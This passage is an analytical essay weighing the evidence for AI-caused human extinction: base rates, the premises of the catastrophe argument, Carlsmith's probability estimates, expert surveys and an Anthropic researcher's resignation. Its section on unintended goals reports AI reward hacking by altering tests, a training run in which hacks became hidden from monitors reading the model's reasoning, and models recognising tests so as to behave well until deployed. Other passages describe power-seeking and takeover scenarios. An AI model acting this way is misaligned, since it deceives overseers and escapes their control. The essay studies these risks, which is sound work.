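P(true | sign) = 0.6b / (0.6b + 0.15(1 − b)).

The sign is equally good evidence in both cases, and only the base rate differs. With Mazur's 18 valid warnings out of 31 as the base rate, the probability that a warning is valid would be 85%, and with a base rate of 1%, it would be 4%. Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence about AI and still disagree widely because one compares AI to vaccine scares and the other compares it to asbestos.

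It is easy to pick past cases that give the answer one wants. Anyone who compares AI with a list of technology myths will find that past fears were false, because such lists are made up of false fears. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price instead compares warnings about AI with those before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers tried to stop the launch because they feared that cold weather would stiffen the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA launched it anyway, and seven astronauts died. Price considers the objection that the engineers, unlike people who worry about AI, had objective probabilities. He replies that the engineers had no large statistical trials either and had to rely on qualitative judgment.

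Price is right about that, but the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, which is more direct evidence than anyone has of extinction by AI. The case is also famous because the shuttle broke apart, while hardly anyone remembers the launches that worried an engineer and went well.

The atmosphere and collider cases look closest to AI, since they also concern a technology that might destroy everyone. In both, though, physicists could calculate the danger from well-tested theories, and with the colliders they could see that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. No natural process has produced a superintelligence that people could observe. Teller assumed the worst about every uncertain quantity and showed that a nitrogen reaction would still die out. No one can do the same for AI research, because the worst assumptions there lead to runaway self-improvement.

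Twenty-five years ago AI looked more like grey goo, a hypothetical machine that hardly anyone had a serious plan to build, than it does now. Engineers knew what the year 2000 bug was, when it would cause failures and how to fix it, but nobody knows these things about misalignment. As with asbestos, companies earn a lot of money from AI while others bear much of the risk, but asbestos workers were already ill when Deane wrote her report.

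The right class also depends on the feared event. Mazur's 31 cases are a reasonable starting point for judging the alarm that AI will seriously harm some people, because they are mostly alarms of that kind. Every harm in his valid cases left nearly everyone alive, so they are a poor starting point for extinction. The woman of 35 would have to start from about 1.3% for the invented sign to bring her to her 5% estimate of extinction. She can't determine from any list of past alarms whether that is the right starting point, so her estimate has to depend mainly on evidence about AI itself.

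## Which steps in the argument for AI catastrophe rest on evidence?

Most versions of the argument for AI catastrophe have roughly these premises:

1. AI will greatly exceed human abilities.
2. Progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research on AI.
3. Such systems may pursue goals that nobody intended.
4. They could gain decisive power over people.
5. People will fail to prevent this.
6. The result would be extinction or a permanent loss of control.

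The argument needs every premise except the second. If AI reached the same abilities slowly, the rest of the argument would still work, though people would have longer to respond.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the most confident version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, replied that after sixty years nobody had observed any of the phenomena the argument requires. He overstates the claims he criticizes, because his summary of the book leaves out the condition about today's methods and he treats the *AI 2027* scenario as a prediction of near-certain doom. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented that scenario as "one of many possible futures" and gave it a second, more hopeful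 ending. But it is fair to ask for observations, and the evidence differs from premise to premise.

### Abilities beyond the human range

The first premise has the most direct support. For example, OpenAI's mathematical papers of October 2026 dealt with problems that no human mathematician had solved. Proofs are good evidence of ability because people, and often computers, can check them step by step.

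Results like these have made some objections outdated. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI models were easy to fool, made up falsehoods and sometimes failed at causal reasoning. Models still make such mistakes, but they no longer show that AI is far below human level at demanding intellectual work. El Louadi called the models of November 2025 "narrow", a label that is hard to apply to systems that solve open problems in mathematics and also write software.

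The step from current AI to a superintelligence is an extrapolation. Mathematics suits AI training unusually well because a computer can check the answers quickly. Nobody can check a negotiating strategy or a plan for a new company that quickly, so progress on such tasks may be slower.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to take decades to do so. After a method is invented, somebody has to build useful products with it, and organizations have to change how they work, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A new proof doesn't refute this, because it is evidence only of what AI can do, not of what people will let it do. But the objection is weakest inside AI companies, where the people who build the systems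 are also their first users.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic had handed over about a quarter of its research and development to AI by August 2026, but a company could do that without working any faster. The AI Futures Project lists several estimates of the speed-up, and they vary a lot. METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic staff who answered an internal survey in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for the labor of AI research as a whole.

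The spread greatly affects forecasts. In one of their methods, Lifland and colleagues subtract one from the speed-up, so that zero means AI makes no difference, then estimate how quickly the result doubles and extrapolate. The lowest figure above gives 0.04 and the highest gives 3, which is 75 times as much, or more than six doublings.

METR later estimated that progress across Anthropic, not just its programmers' work, had sped up roughly twofold. Lifland and colleagues report that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, so there is now direct, if imprecise, evidence that AI speeds up AI research. El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed a loop that keeps accelerating without human help.

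El Louadi's other evidence is weaker. He sees diminishing returns in the annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025 while yearly research spending rose towards $250 billion. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as models get near the top, however fast they are improving at other things. He also thinks that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more skeptical of one. But if the loop can start only once machines can do AI research, both believers and skeptics would have predicted no explosion in 1975 or 2005, so its absence in those years is little evidence for either side.

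The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that AI may reach human level, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore have in mind faster growth, such as hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

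Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down instead:

- Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold.
- One slow component can hold back a whole process. If AI sped up nine-tenths of the work without limit, the whole would still go only ten times as fast.
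- Factories and power supplies take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather forecasts.

The last of these depends on the choice of units. On the Elo scale for chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure that has grown exponentially. One candidate now is METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. In 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how long the tasks would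 have to be for a model that completes them to automate a programmer's job.

The disagreement about ideas getting harder to find comes down to one number. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by its difficulty. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence *I*, and that difficulty grows as *I* to the power *a*. Then, for some constant *c*,

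d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^(1 − *a*)

Growth is exponential if *a* is 0, meaning each improvement is as hard as the last, and only linear if *a* is 1. Hyperbolic growth requires *a* to be negative, meaning improvement gets easier as AI gets smarter. Bostrom's example uses −1, which he supported by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant.

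His case against an explosion of many orders of magnitude still looks strong to me as an argument about evidence, because we can infer little from a twofold speed-up over about a year about what happens after many rounds of improvement.

 It is a weaker case against alarm. A tenfold speed-up, which his bottleneck example allows, would fit ten years of progress into one.

Thorstad adds that catastrophe is harder to argue for without an intelligence explosion. Slower progress would give rivals and governments time to react, less powerful systems would be less able to destroy humanity, and a distant threat gives people less reason to act today. The third point largely no longer applies. Thorstad worried that safety work on current systems might be useless for the very different systems of a distant future, but researchers can now do that work on systems that already carry out AI research.

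### Goals that nobody intended

Developers train a model by rewarding behavior that scores well, but the score never captures exactly what they want. Sometimes a model earns the reward through a shortcut, such as altering the test its code is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they have seen it often enough to leave no doubt that AI systems do things their makers didn't intend.

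Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while hacking-related words in its reasoning became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, that share stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the increase.

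If the percentages all describe the same solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have seen hacks fall from 89 to 80 and thought that the model was improving.

The finished Argon model did better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that it didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may well mean developers are getting the problem under control. But Google's accident is a reason to ask how the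 testers detected cheating, because it is harder for a model to fool a check of what it did than of what it wrote.

El Louadi takes the known failures as signs that models are harmless. He points out that models flatter their users, which he considers nothing like the cold pursuit of power that the argument predicts. Flattery isn't hostile, but it is a small example of the third premise, because developers wanted accurate answers and got a system that tells people what they want to hear. He also writes that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but he cites no source for this.

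None of these findings shows that a model has a lasting goal that it would pursue against people's wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares get from reward hacking to such a goal partly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, yet humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise give it desires that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

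The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worries about the same outcome, pointed out a weakness in such comparisons in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of how they build AI. Developers can look for unwanted behavior and retrain the model. Carlsmith thought it plausible that selecting strongly against the power-seeking they can observe would help a lot.

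Testing a model before deployment might not reveal a bad goal if the model can tell when people are observing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness as a precondition of the danger. Some systems would have to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with a bad goal and that knowledge would have a reason to behave well until people deployed it. There is direct evidence that training produces unintended behavior, but the claim that it will produce lasting, dangerous goals in much more capable systems is an extrapolation.

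### Decisive power

Some researchers have tried to prove a version of Bostrom's argument that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that in certain simplified worlds, the best strategy for most goals keeps more options open. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to such proofs and finds that they apply to Turner's model and to an earlier one that Soares co-wrote. Even a correct theorem about most possible goals would not show which goals training produces, because developers don't choose goals at random.

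The closest thing to an observed case of AI gaining power over humanity is the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, but access to one company's servers is far less than that.

Only scenarios support the rest of the argument. Carlsmith suggests that a power-seeking system might hack into computers and run copies of itself on them, make or steal money, pay or deceive people into working for it, take over automated factories, and threaten people with weapons. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith doesn't show in enough detail how such abilities would let it permanently defeat humanity. That would be harder than most people think, since even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short.

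Richards and colleagues give the fullest argument that AI couldn't cause human extinction. They point out that greater intelligence doesn't usually drive extinctions. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting it, or by changing its environment, and they think AI can do none of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would want to preserve us, just as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people could intervene at each step towards such an economy.

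Their point about dependence still holds, since AI can't yet maintain its own hardware. But it gives us reason to expect a power-seeking machine to wait, as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would, rather than never act. A machine that needed workers would also have to keep some people alive, but not necessarily all eight billion, and it might not need to leave any of them free or in charge.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think they need to describe how an AI would defeat humanity, because a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that he will lose without predicting its moves. This is a fair reply to someone who demands the exact plan, but it is less convincing as proof that the AI would win. A chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent and knows all the rules. A new AI system would start with very few resources and would have to learn some of how the world works through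 slow physical experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to perform well in less important jobs before people let it run anything important, and that one that disastrously misunderstood its instructions would fail in those jobs first. This process should catch incompetent systems, but it would be less likely to catch one that understood its instructions perfectly and was following them only until it had a better opportunity to act against them.

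### Whether people would stop it

Carlsmith expects smaller disasters to come first, such as AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and he thinks people might contain these and learn from them. People have held back from risky technologies before. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued similarly that AI failures short of extinction will come before any that cause it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which collects such objections, replies that waiting for trouble is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. The comparison fits a catastrophe already under way, but Shah was talking about smaller failures.

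There are better reasons to doubt that people would react in time. Fast progress leaves little time between the first serious accident and one from which people can't recover. A company that spends heavily on safety may lose out to competitors that spend less. And a system with long-term goals may behave well for years after people start using it, because resisting human control isn't yet worth the risk.

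Even El Louadi supplies some evidence for this premise. He describes repeated failures to get a moratorium on AI, blames them on deep economic forces, and estimates that trillions of dollars are going into AI hardware. If those forces are as strong as he thinks, they could also push companies past the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues are counting on. But people have so far had to decide based on forecasts, and they might act very differently after a disaster.

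Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until safety and security are much better. If such a pause worked, the fifth premise would be false. The premise is therefore partly a prediction about how people will respond to warnings like his, so no measurement of AI systems can settle it.

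### What the loss would amount to

The last premise is mostly a value judgment. If a permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe by definition, evidence can do little to test the premise. Carlsmith shares Bostrom's doubt that a superintelligence would discover what is truly good and act on it. A program designed to lose at chess, for example, gets better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, and doesn't start trying to win. Carlsmith accepts that people might one day rightly choose to share power with AI, but thinks the choice should be theirs.

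A machine that took control could still leave people alive, either because it needed them or because it had no reason to kill them. The chance that humanity loses control therefore has to be estimated separately from the chance that everyone dies, and the woman with the 5% estimate was thinking of extinction.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability that each step in his version of the argument would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier steps did, and multiplied these probabilities.

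| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
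| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable". His low and high guesses for each step gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the individual steps.

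Anyone can redo the calculation with later evidence. Treating the first two steps as certain, which is now nearly right, and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9%. But Carlsmith's 40% for the third step, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, took into account that researchers had fifty years to make progress. Someone who thinks they have only a few years might raise it to 60%, which gives 14.8%, while someone impressed by the recent fall in cheating might lower it to 20%, which gives 4.9%. The total depends heavily on this step, for which the evidence is mostly extrapolation.

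Skeptics like to divide the argument for AI catastrophe into many steps, because each added step can only lower the probability of the conclusion. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention the objection that AI becomes an existential risk only if many separate things all happen. They reply that AI is already harmful. This doesn't answer the objection, because present harm doesn't show that every step will happen.

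Yudkowsky has a better answer, based on an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If each step gets 90%, six steps give 53% and twenty give 12%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they judge a later one, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are.

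Suppose there is a 50% chance that giving AI the right goals is hard. If it is hard, each of three further steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct chance of all three happening is 36.5%, because if the first step happens, giving AI the right goals is probably hard, which makes the next steps much more likely. Carlsmith knew about this problem and made his probabilities conditional on the earlier steps to avoid it, but his critics think he didn't raise them enough. When he compressed the argument into three steps as a check, he again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to his original figures. Soares put the same three steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%.

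The bias can also run the other way, because a detailed story often seems more probable than it is. Carlsmith himself sensed that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong. He also expected that talking about AI mostly with people who were already worried about it would distort his judgment. Multiplying probabilities can also make catastrophe look likely. If survival required four things to go right and each had an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 41% chance of surviving, but nobody has shown that it needs all four.

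However people divide up the argument, they can work out how probable each premise must be to support a confident conclusion. Suppose someone grants that AI will greatly exceed human abilities and that losing control of it would be a catastrophe, leaving the premises about goals, power and prevention. To conclude that catastrophe is 95% likely, she has to give these three an average probability of about 98%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. For a one-in-a-million chance, the average has to be 1%. The only direct evidence is of unintended behavior. People extrapolate from it to lasting goals and rely on scenarios for the rest, so it is hard to see how anyone could justify either estimate.

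## How much weight should the estimates of experts and insiders carry?

Current evidence can't settle whether a far more capable AI would have lasting goals of its own, or whether people would stop it in time. Most people therefore rely on the judgment of those who know more about AI, but these experts disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction range from effectively zero to near certainty.

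### What the experts estimated

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts carried out the largest survey, with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The researchers worded the question about extinction in three ways for different respondents, and each version also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its power.

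The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute tried another method, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. They had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another, but their forecasts still differed widely at the end. In this tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

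The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced as a monthly survey of experts and the public. Panelists gave the forecasts in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) between May 19 and June 10, 2026. They estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They considered two scenarios for AI in 2030. Under slow progress, it is still only a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

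| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes the same, no date given | 10% (mean 19.4%) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
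| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

The 2026 figures are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction. In 2022 the AI specialists thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction. If LEAP's experts see it the same way, their 10% corresponds to roughly a 2.5% chance of extinction, and their 2% to about 0.5%. To get a single figure, one also has to estimate how likely rapid progress is. The panel answered four months before OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical papers, so some panelists may now think rapid progress is more likely.

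In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, though a person can expect that and still see a 10% chance of disaster. Superforecasters are concerned about AI in general. Their median estimate was a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

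### Problems with the numbers

In 2023, researchers who were asked about the chance of human extinction through loss of control of AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about extinction through AI advances of any kind gave 5%. The first chance can't be higher than the second, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction through AI advances. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself, but many respondents evidently didn't have a settled estimate. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116.

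Professional forecasters make mistakes with wording too. In an early wave of LEAP, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported their answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error, and the institute corrected it.

Another problem is that only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. Depending on the question's wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of those who answered saw more than a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If the figure was 45% and everyone who didn't respond would have put the chance at 10% or less, the share among all the researchers contacted would be about 7%. If they would all have put it above 10%, the share would be about 92%. The true share is very unlikely to be near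 either extreme, partly because the invitation gave few hints about the topic, but nobody can work it out from the answers alone.

Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard University about the existential risk of AI answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event started. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%. AI had improved since 2023, but most of the difference from the AI Impacts result probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

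Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so the best substitute is a record on easier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

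The scores don't show that superforecasters are calm about extinction because they underestimate AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and there was no clear relation between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. But many of those questions were about things like the price of hydrogen, and skill at forecasting that isn't very relevant here. The AI questions are more relevant, but there were only four.

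LEAP's experts may be making the same mistake. In the spring of 2026, their median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the best AI would complete software tasks that take people about 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours. METR had already measured one model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Why informed people disagree

Some experts haven't come across the arguments for worrying about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's argument about why machines would seek power. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could mean that the arguments convince people who study them, or that people who find the topic silly don't read about it, just as people who know a lot of astrological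 terms are more likely to believe in astrology. Either way, surveys of machine learning researchers include people who have never thought much about the question.

Some people still disagree about AI risk after weeks of discussion, so ignorance can't fully explain the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 worried specialists and 11 skeptics. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the skeptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would have some severe effect, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast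 change will come and how well people will adapt, and knowledge of machine learning helps only a little in judging either.

People who want one number from such a panel also have to choose how to combine the answers. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds here are 0.25 and 0.0012, so their geometric mean is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%, or about a sixth of the ordinary average.

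### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He said that executives who speak in measured terms to the press admit in private that they are afraid.

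Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human goals, replied that Coxon was right about what people at the company believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He considers the danger from existing models low but worries about superintelligence. He said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

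Such warnings were old, but this one reached people who had never heard them. Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's (2026) *Fortune* commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. Forlini thought the July break-in at Hugging Face had prepared the public for the warning. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". A former British minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and within a week the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all urging a slowdown.

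As the posts spread, people began treating them as predictions of doom. Coxon had reported a belief about what *could* happen, without giving a probability, and Hubinger's 10% is far from a prediction that everyone will be dead by 2036.

Other insiders have given higher estimates, but these differ in the outcome, time frame and conditions they cover. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, provided that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite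 catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the event. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year. The woman who puts the risk at 5% for the rest of the century is assuming about 0.07% a year, so Hubinger's estimate is roughly fifteen times as high as hers, though 10% is only twice 5%. Williams's estimate comes to 33% a year, but only if the world does nothing.

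### What an insider is in a position to know

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, answered Coxon two days later. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his account of what people at both companies think, since Coxon had worked at both and Hubinger's reply corroborated him. But Marcus saw little reason to believe that people at these companies understand how the world works outside their technical field.

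Insiders can also report how AI systems behave. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models now routinely recognize when someone is testing them. Outsiders can check this by running their own tests. I think Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence deserves more weight than his 10% estimate, because he runs the team that would have to produce the plan and the admission doesn't make his employer look good.

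His 10%, by contrast, depends on whether governments would step in, whether a machine could defeat armies, and whether factories could run without people. An alignment researcher may have thought about these questions more than most people, but he has no special access to the answers. Marcus complains that nobody in Coxon's camp has given a sophisticated account of how a motive plus superintelligence would kill every human. That is a serious gap, and Carlsmith's critics found the same one in his account of how AI would gain power.

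Marcus's own forecast has the same weakness. He tells readers that they don't need to worry about extinction by 2030, which is also a claim about armies, governments and supply chains, and he is no more an expert on those than Coxon is. His forecast is easier to believe because it covers only a few years and because killing everyone is hard, not because of his expertise. He doesn't think AI is safe, though. In October he warned that it would cost lives and that companies couldn't be left to police themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

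Forlini objected instead that Coxon's post was vague, with no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and no proposal. This is fair as far as it concerns misconduct, because anyone who accuses two companies of acting irresponsibly should say what they did. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners later. The missing proposal is less of a problem, because a person can identify a danger without knowing how to prevent it.

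In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that the resignation of Coxon, a junior researcher, had caused such a frenzy. He argued that journalists had let the industry set the terms of the debate because they assumed that the people who make a technology know best. He thought the right response to people like Coxon was to address this framing rather than the probabilities. Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on the fate of humankind. But "not from AI" is a claim about probability, and criticizing the framing can't support it. He also admits that Hinton, unlike Coxon, is not a junior figure.

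Outsiders also don't hear from a random sample of insiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies employ 10,000 researchers, and that one in a thousand would resign in public even if the danger were negligible. Ten such resignations would then be unsurprising, and a single one would be almost no evidence of danger. The share of staff who agree is more informative. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government for measures that would deliberately slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI, which is much harder to attribute to a few eccentrics. The signatures still aren't 1,300 independent judgments, since many of the signatories work together and read the same things. Insiders are also selected in the other direction, because people who think that building AI is reckless often don't apply for the jobs.

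### Is alarm good for business?

Many critics think that the warnings are a sales technique. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that monitors automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies are doing something new by talking about enormous future dangers so that politicians lose interest in present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and come to believe that only its makers can handle the technology.

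Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of the executives who signed kept to it. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating warnings of extinction and praising voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This shows that talk of extinction can be politically convenient, but not that executives invented it for that purpose. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge were writing about the dangers decades before these companies existed. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

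Marcus goes further, writing that every time someone screams that AI will kill us all, investors "toss in billions more". Investors have put in billions, but over the same years the products improved and revenue grew, which would have attracted money without the warnings. Even Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. A few days of falling prices prove little, but effective advertising should have had the opposite effect.

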